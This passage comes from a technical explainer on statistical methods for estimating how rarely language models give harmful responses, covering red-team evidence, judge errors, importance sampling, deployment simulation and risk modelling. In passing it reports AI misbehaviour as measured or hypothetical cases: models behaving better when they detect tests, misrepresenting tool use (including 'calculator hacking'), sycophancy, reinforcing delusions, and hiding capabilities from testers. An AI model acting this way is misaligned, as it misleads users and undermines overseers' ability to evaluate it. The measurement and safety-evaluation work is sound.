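Kaur illustrates this with invented values. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that if the harm rate per trial is 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If it succeeds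 equally often against both, its failure is no evidence of whether the model is safe.

So a high attack success rate doesn't make a procedure informative. To weigh a failed campaign, the team needs to know how often the procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and at least an upper limit on how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. The second figure is harder to get because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. Even the first figure can mislead if the model under test detects the test and behaves better than usual.

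The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one campaign, not 100 independent trials. A second trial requires starting again with a different attacker or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

The judge affects both probabilities. Kaur notes that the harm rate in these formulas is the rate at which the scoring rule counts responses as harmful, so a stricter judge could raise a rare harm above the limit. This helps only if the additional flags are more common on unsafe models than on safe ones. Suppose the running example's judge reads 520 responses from a model whose harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The flag rate is about 5% in both cases, and a typical count of 26 flags has a likelihood ratio of 0.997. A clean result would have a ratio of about 0.79, but the chance of getting one is less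 than 1 in 300 billion. A test can therefore have a respectable evidential ceiling even though the team will almost certainly learn nothing useful from it.

### Prompts that succeed or fail together

All these formulas assume independent trials, but many test sets contain families of prompts built from the same template. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest. The earlier correction for repeated answers to one prompt works here too. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, where m is the average family size. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%.

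Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate, since the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the chance of finding no harm. A beta-binomial model, which gives every family its own harm rate, calculates that chance directly. With the same families and correlation, it gives an upper bound of about 1.2%. The simple correction gives too high a bound here, but ignoring the families would give one half as large as it should be.

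Kaur's example of repeated answers is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that for four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Each of the four prompts could have drawn one to five harmful responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

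The rate per response is closer to what users experience, though the prompts were not a sample of ordinary use. To calculate it with a proper interval, readers would need the number of harmful responses to each prompt. The card reported that about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected, which hints at a strong correlation between responses to the same prompt.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

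Kaur's limit applies to tests that only count harmful responses. Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can also learn from a harmless response, because they can calculate how likely the model was to write a harmful one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. They use these probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives many more prompts than the test contained. Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will probably include some with higher probabilities than any in the test.

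The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It has four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line: log(share) = a × score + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, the share expected for the worst of n prompts. This gives a score of −(log n + b) ÷ a, which converts back into a probability.

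If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 100,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 8.0, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of about one in 3,000.

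Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

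The direction of the errors matters for safety because forecasts that are too low understate the risk. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues saved computing time by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing dangerous information, or a key word within it, instead of judging whether its responses were harmful. A model can give the same information in many other sentences, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or more responses per prompt and counted those that contained the key word. In 75% of cases, these forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.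 But the key word is also an imperfect measure of harm, since it could appear in a warning or a wrong answer.

The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. A test of 100 prompts may contain none of the dangerous kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) addresses the second assumption by changing the AI agents themselves, fine-tuning them so that forecasts from a small set of tasks hold up on a larger one.

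### Sampling from a more harmful version of the model

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for every prompt, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sample from a version of the model that they have altered to give harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration:

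estimate = average of [probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model] × verdict

The average is over all sampled responses, and the verdict is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. A flagged response that the altered model is 5,000 times as likely to write as the original model counts as 1/5,000 of a flag. Suppose the judge flags half of 500 responses from the altered model, and each flagged response has that weight. The estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If the team had sampled 500 responses from the original model, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no flags.

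Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 responses per prompt. The estimates were about as good as the counts, with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The comparison doesn't test the rarest cases, because a count from 10,000 responses is very noisy for probabilities near one in 10,000, and they excluded prompts where the direct count was zero. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low for these counts to confirm.

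The prompts were 313 plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. For each model, the table shows the directly counted share of requests that led to at least one flagged response.

| Model | One response, always choosing the likeliest word | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
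| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of these five models would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with one response per request. These are small open models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the leading commercial models fail.

The probability of harm also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was about one in 7 million for the original wording and one in 700 for the worst rephrasing. An accurate probability for one prompt can therefore be far off for another prompt that asks for the same thing.

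They then used the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the highest probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rephrasings at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both parts. Predicting the risk from new kinds of request would be harder.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability one in 20,000, and the altered model almost always fails in the first way. Most batches of samples will contain only the first kind of failure, so the estimate will settle near one in 20,000, half the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They describe a method that alters the model step by step while trying to keep all the ways of failing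 in proportion, and they tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. Those events were simple enough to have reliable reference probabilities. Harmful advice has no such reference, so a team could not check whether its altered model had missed a way of failing.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimated how often a model trained to write secure code would still write insecure code. On one task, where the altered model never produced the kinds of failure that the original did, the estimate from importance sampling was about 1% of the true rate.

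The paper's own method measures the failure rate in an altered model and how quickly that rate changes with the strength of the alteration, then extrapolates back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. The least accurate estimate was about an eighth of the direct count. The method assumes that the trend stays the same all the way back to the original model, and the tests covered only short pieces of code from one model.

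### Judge errors in the tail

In that study, a program could check whether the code was insecure. Identifying harmful advice usually requires a judge, and neither extrapolation nor importance sampling corrects the judge's mistakes. Both methods estimate the probability that the judge flags a response, however many samples the team uses.

When harms are rare, false positives can dominate the results even at a rate too small to notice in an ordinary test. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors are independent, 63% of requests will have at least one false flag after 10,000 responses, which is not far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rule of three applies to the judge as well. To show that its false positive rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to label about 30,000 harmless responses and find no false flags. A calibration set with 400 harmless responses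 can at best show that the rate is below 0.75%.

The results for the other models suggest that false flags don't explain all of the Llama flags. The same judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so if its errors are independent, its false positive rate on that model averages at most about two in 100,000. But judges can err much more often on one model than on another, so this comparison doesn't show how many of the Llama flags were right.

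Most responses to a harmful request are plain refusals, which a good judge almost never flags. The rare flagged responses are more likely to be half-answers, confused text and vague general advice, where judges do worst. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people considered only about 22% of the responses flagged by a StrongREJECT judge harmful. Angell and colleagues also used a StrongREJECT judge. If its precision were the same on their samples, an estimated probability of one in 10,000 would mean that only about one in 45,000 responses was both flagged and harmful. Harmful responses that the judge misses would raise the true probability. If it caught only 20% of them, the true probability would be five times as high, or about one in 9,000.

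Judge errors can distort a forecast less predictably. The method of Jones and colleagues relies on the ten highest probabilities, and a prompt can be among them because the judge tends to misclassify its answers. The fitted line would then describe the judge's mistakes, and extending it to a million prompts would predict more mistakes.

Importance sampling makes these errors easier to measure, because the altered model produces hundreds of flagged responses for people to read, where the original would produce almost none. Replacing each verdict in the estimate with a human label removes the false flags. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged responses and applying the same weights gives an estimate of the misses. The responses with the largest weights need the most careful reading, because a single wrong label on one of them could change the estimated probability severalfold.

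## From test prompts to rates in deployment

All the rates so far describe responses to prompts that a tester chose. How often a deployed model gives harmful responses also depends on how often users send similar prompts. Williams and colleagues report test and deployment rates for the same OpenAI models. Their test set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The table compares GPT-5.1's results on this set with how often an automated grader flagged the model's responses in ordinary ChatGPT use.

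| Category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Flagged in use, per 100,000 responses | Test rate ÷ rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | 125 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 | 420 |
| Violence | 14.5% | 11.3 | 1,280 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | 1,310 |
| Extremism | 0% | 2.0 | 0 |

The ratio in the last column varies so much that no single factor converts a test rate into a deployment rate. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, unsafe responses involving sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in ChatGPT.

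### Weighting each type of request by its share of traffic

A test rate says something about deployment only in combination with the mix of requests that users send:

deployed harm rate = sum over request types of (share of traffic × harm rate within the type)

Suppose a service receives two types of request. Dangerous requests like those in the running example's campaign get a harmful response 3.5% of the time, and all other requests get one in a million times. The team knows the share of dangerous requests only to within a factor of 100, somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. For each million requests, the formula gives:

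| Share of dangerous requests | Harmful responses to dangerous requests | Harmful responses to other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 | 1 | 36 |

The total varies 27-fold, although the model and its attack results are the same in every row. In the top row, most of the harmful responses come from ordinary requests, which the red team never tested. By the rule of three, confirming that ordinary requests produce a harmful response only one time in a million would take about three million responses, all of them harmless.

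A single best estimate leaves out most of this. If the share is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, its average is about one in 4,650, more than twice the middle value. The expected total is then 8.5 per million. A team can use that figure to calculate an expected number of harmful responses, but if it publishes the figure, it should publish the range too.

More red teaming would do little to narrow the range, because the table would be the same even if the 3.5% were measured perfectly. Studying the traffic would help more. At the low end of the range, a random sample of a million requests would contain about ten dangerous ones. That is enough to estimate the share of dangerous requests to within roughly a factor of two, but those ten would be hard to find.

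The formula also assumes that the harm rate within a type is the same in the test as in traffic. A red team disguises its requests, while many real users who want something dangerous may ask for it directly and get a refusal. If only a tenth of the dangerous requests in traffic are as well disguised as the red team's, and the model refuses the rest, the values in the column for dangerous requests fall to a tenth. Splitting the type into plain and disguised requests solves this, but then the team needs to know the share of each in traffic.

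The harm rate within each type has to be measured on the current model, even if each type's share of traffic comes from older data, because harm rates can change between models. For example, Anthropic measured half as much sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, avoids the need to define types and estimate their shares. It takes a random sample of real conversations, so each type of request appears about as often as it does in traffic. The procedure has four steps:

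1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grader count the known kinds. These counts are the forecast.
4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 Thinking models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including disallowed content, such as hate, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and use through OpenAI's API, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who use any of these.

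The simulation's forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. Williams and colleagues compared them with Challenging Prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it elicited no unsafe responses from any of the models and so couldn't show a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

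In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

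The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had registered a formal comparison with this no-change forecast. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is higher the more surprising the observed count is under the forecast. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates. Three categories account for most of the result:

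| Category | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Rates are per 100,000 responses. The simulation's large advantage on lying about tools and its disadvantage on fabricated facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit.

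The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only cases where assuming no change was substantially wrong. The simulation was closer in three of the other nine categories. Before release, a developer doesn't know which group a category will fall into.

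The team registered its first forecasts in March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing them, the team corrected two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in estimating rates (p = 0.047) is therefore not a confirmed prediction.

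To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own traffic. Because the users' requests were unchanged, any large difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation's technical setup, such as how tools behave. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can improve a setup more easily than they can predict new user behaviour. However, all the models came from one series, and a model with very different abilities might attract different requests.

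Simulation also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests.

Outside researchers usually can't get a company's private conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, which contains chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT data.

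The method regenerates only one response, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model. An attacker's last message answered the old model's refusal, and the attacker might have written something different to the new one. According to OpenAI, the method also can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it complements red teaming but doesn't replace it.

### The same grader before and after release

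GPT-5 Thinking models graded both the simulated responses used for the forecast and the real responses used to measure the outcome, with the same instructions. Agreement between the forecast and the outcome shows that the simulated responses resemble the real ones, but the absolute rate could still be wrong because the graders can make the same mistakes on both.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The grader flags about 109 responses per 100,000 both in the simulation and after release. The forecast therefore appears accurate, even though both figures are about 11 times the true rate.

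The flag rate limits how high the false positive rate can be. The grader flagged 2.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses for showing awareness of a test, so it can't have wrongly flagged many more than that. But the flag rate doesn't show whether any of those flags were right or how many cases the grader missed. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect.

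### Oversampling risky conversations and weighting back

Labelling a plain random sample is inefficient when harm is rare, because nearly all the labels go to harmless conversations. Social media companies have the same problem when they measure prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures prevalence every day. The system gives each post a chance of selection proportional to its views times a risk score, then has a language model label the selected posts. Each label counts in inverse proportion to the post's chance of selection, which removes the bias from choosing risky posts more often.

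The same approach works for conversations with an AI model. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations have high risk scores, and a team labels 1,000 from this group and 1,000 from the rest. The team finds 100 harmful conversations in the high-risk sample and none in the low-risk one. Each labeled high-risk conversation represents 10, so the estimate is 1,000 harmful conversations in a million, or 0.1%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 100 of the 2,000 labeled conversations, or 5%.

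The risk score affects only which conversations the team reads, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a severely outdated score widened the confidence interval by 63% but changed the average estimate by less than 0.3%. In real use at Pinterest, risk-based sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

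Favouring risky items too strongly can widen the interval, because the few low-risk items in the sample then carry very large weights. In the simulation, sampling in proportion to the score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Using the fourth power of the score raised violations to 20% of the sample, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

As with importance sampling, the labels with the largest weights need the most careful checking. In the million-conversation example, each low-risk label represents 990 conversations. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise about one false flag in that sample, which would roughly double the estimate.

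Sampling this way reduces sampling error but not the judge's errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true prevalence and the labelling model's false positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. They therefore tune the model mainly to avoid false positives, and recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They estimate the model's error rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample, because risky or popular posts may be harder to judge.

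### Nuclear questions in real traffic

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. In a test on synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic concluded that the classifier would probably not flag legitimate discussions.

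The test was too small to support that conclusion for real traffic. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that it used more than 300 prompts. The test produced no false positives, so the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must all be missed harmful prompts. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were just over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With no false positives in 80 harmless prompts, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 3.7%.

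Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon. Ten million conversations then contain 100 such attempts, and the classifier catches about 95. The table shows how many of the classifier's flags would be right.

| False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

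All three false positive rates are consistent with the test. To rule out a rate above 0.001%, Anthropic would have needed about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

The top row is too pessimistic, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear topics and the classifier would almost never flag them. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear topics, and the 3.7% applies only to those conversations, there are still about 370 false flags, and only 20% of all flags are right.

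Real traffic did produce false flags. Anthropic reports that when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This confirms that it can detect such prompts but doesn't show how often real users send them.

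Even human reviewers may not be able to settle every flagged case. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that AI companies can struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. The rate of dangerous requests therefore depends on whether a team counts worrying content or bad intentions, and a transcript often shows only the content.

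### An estimate from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies to estimate a low rate in real AI use. It analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning cases where the AI could undermine a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found the most common severe form, reality distortion (such as confirming a user's delusions), in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic puts the other two severe forms at one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions.

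In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with little relevance, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, three for disempowerment potential and four for related conditions such as the user's vulnerability.

To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Sharma and colleagues took the conversations from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and deliberately included many that looked severe. Opus matched 74.3% of the 350 labels exactly and was within one level on 96.3%.

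This level of agreement is reasonable for finding patterns, but it can't confirm a rate of 0.076%. With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way, but the judge's errors could be much larger. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion, which is 1% of those that passed the first stage. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, false flags alone could account for all of them. Limiting false flags to about a tenth of the total would require a false positive rate below 0.1%. To show that, Opus would have to rate about 3,000 harmless conversations from the second stage without wrongly rating any as severe.

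Agreement within one level doesn't help here, because it counts a moderate case that Opus rated severe as a success. In Anthropic's chart, the rate of moderate reality distortion is about one in 245 conversations. If Opus rated a tenth of truly moderate cases as severe, that would add about 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, more than half the published figure.

Missed cases, by contrast, lower the estimate. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first stage discarded 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This test compared one model with another and used no human labels, so it doesn't count cases that both would miss. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

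The study also shows how much rates depend on the mix of conversations. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. A service with more personal conversations would have a higher overall rate even with the same model. The published topic shares can't be used directly as weights in the formula because one conversation can belong to several topics, and the five most common topics alone add up to about 135% of conversations.

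In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the rate of disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. High-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. The kinds of people who rate conversations may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

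Such estimates are hard to compare between companies because their definitions and units differ. In the OpenAI study, the grader flagged 5.2 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses as reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The Claude rate for severe reality distortion is 76 per 100,000 conversations. That number is almost 15 times as high, but a conversation may contain dozens of responses, and the Claude category also includes fabricated information. Each company also used its own judge, so the two figures don't show which model reinforces delusions more often.

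## From harmful outputs to harm in the world

Even an exact rate of harmful responses in deployment would leave open how much damage they do. Risk analysts usually get from one to the other by multiplying:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

The table fills in this product for a service that some people use to plan a crime. Every value except the 3.5% is invented.

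| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 people |
| Attempts per person | 20 | 20,000 attempts |
| Chance of a harmful response | 3.5% | 700 responses |
| Chance that the response is good enough to use | 10% | 70 usable responses |
| Chance that a usable response leads to an attack | 1% | 0.7 attacks |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 10% | 0.07 successful attacks |
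| Damage per success | $10 million | $700,000 a year |

Only the third row comes from red teaming, and it assumes that real attackers do as well as the red team. A judge can't estimate the later rows from a transcript, but its definition of harm affects them. If the policy counts only answers someone could act on, the 3.5% already covers part of the fourth row, and applying the 10% as well would count the same doubt twice.

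The 700 harmful responses might go to 700 people, or to 35 people who each found a disguise that works every time. Twenty usable answers to one person don't lead to 20 attacks, so the later rows should start from the number of people who got help.

The total includes attacks that would have happened anyway. If the same 1,000 people would have carried out 0.05 successful attacks a year without the model, the model adds only 0.02 of the 0.07. Analysts call this added part the marginal risk. They call the improvement in an attacker's abilities uplift, which a red-team rate doesn't measure.

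### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to estimate all the factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. It has six steps:

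1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack can give hundreds of possibilities. The cyber study kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors of the product, and break the probability of success into steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as gaining initial access.
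3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators, which are test results that bear on the factors. The cyber study used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.
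6. Turn the estimates into probability distributions and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor, calculates the total and repeats this many times.

A Bayesian network combines the benchmark score and the four factors. It is a diagram in which arrows show which events depend on which others, and each event has a probability given the events that lead to it. The benchmark score is at the top, and the four factors depend on it. If an attack needs every step to succeed, its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. If any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all, the chance of success is one minus the product of the chances that each route fails.

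Experts estimate each step's probability given that the attack got through the step before. This matters because attackers who succeed at one step are often more likely to succeed at the next. If half of all attackers get past each of two steps, a quarter get past both when the successes are unrelated, but half do when the same skilled people succeed at both.

Murray and colleagues considered red-team results as indicators but preferred benchmarks, because red teaming is expensive and its results soon go out of date. The cyber study also assumes that attackers can fully use the model's dangerous abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by using a modified open model, which in effect sets the third row of the table to 100%. A developer with a well-protected model could add its corrected harm rate as another factor, but an attacker refused by one model can switch to another.

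### What the experts estimated

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which needed up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates for all nine scenarios while playing five different experts.

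Claude estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected annual losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and that a model able to solve all the benchmark tasks would increase losses further. Estimated losses fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

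Part of that fall comes from how Claude expressed uncertainty. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, and Claude tended to return narrower, more symmetrical ones. Suppose a factor is 1 nine times out of ten and 11 the tenth time, so its mean is 2. Leaving out the rare high value halves the mean without changing the most likely value.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some of this is expected, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the number of attackers has no such limit. But one expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value for every level of AI ability, which suggests that not everyone used the information provided.

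Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This measures only whether experts allowed for their disagreement with colleagues, so it can't show whether all nine were wrong in the same direction.

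Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates widens such gaps, since three factors that are each 70% too low give a product that is 97% too low. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, and the results for the other eight scenarios are based only on Claude's estimates.

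All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk. The researchers measured each factor's contribution by how much the distribution of total risk would change if that factor's value became known. One good study of a single factor, such as attack success, would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

A separate calculation used logarithms to divide the change in risk itself among the factors. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, risk rises eightfold, and the number of attackers accounts for a third of the rise (log 2 ÷ log 8). Again, no factor dominated across the scenarios, though attempts per attacker never accounted for the largest share.

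The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they argue that publishing numbers still helps because experts can see where they disagree and because a wrong number can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that losses will rise tenfold and they don't, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

The simulation also leaves out some uncertainty. It treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably understates risk when rare events cause most of the damage. They also point out that all the estimates assume the benchmark scores are accurate. If testers failed to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model hid them, every scenario would understate the risk.

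### Probability bands and safety cases

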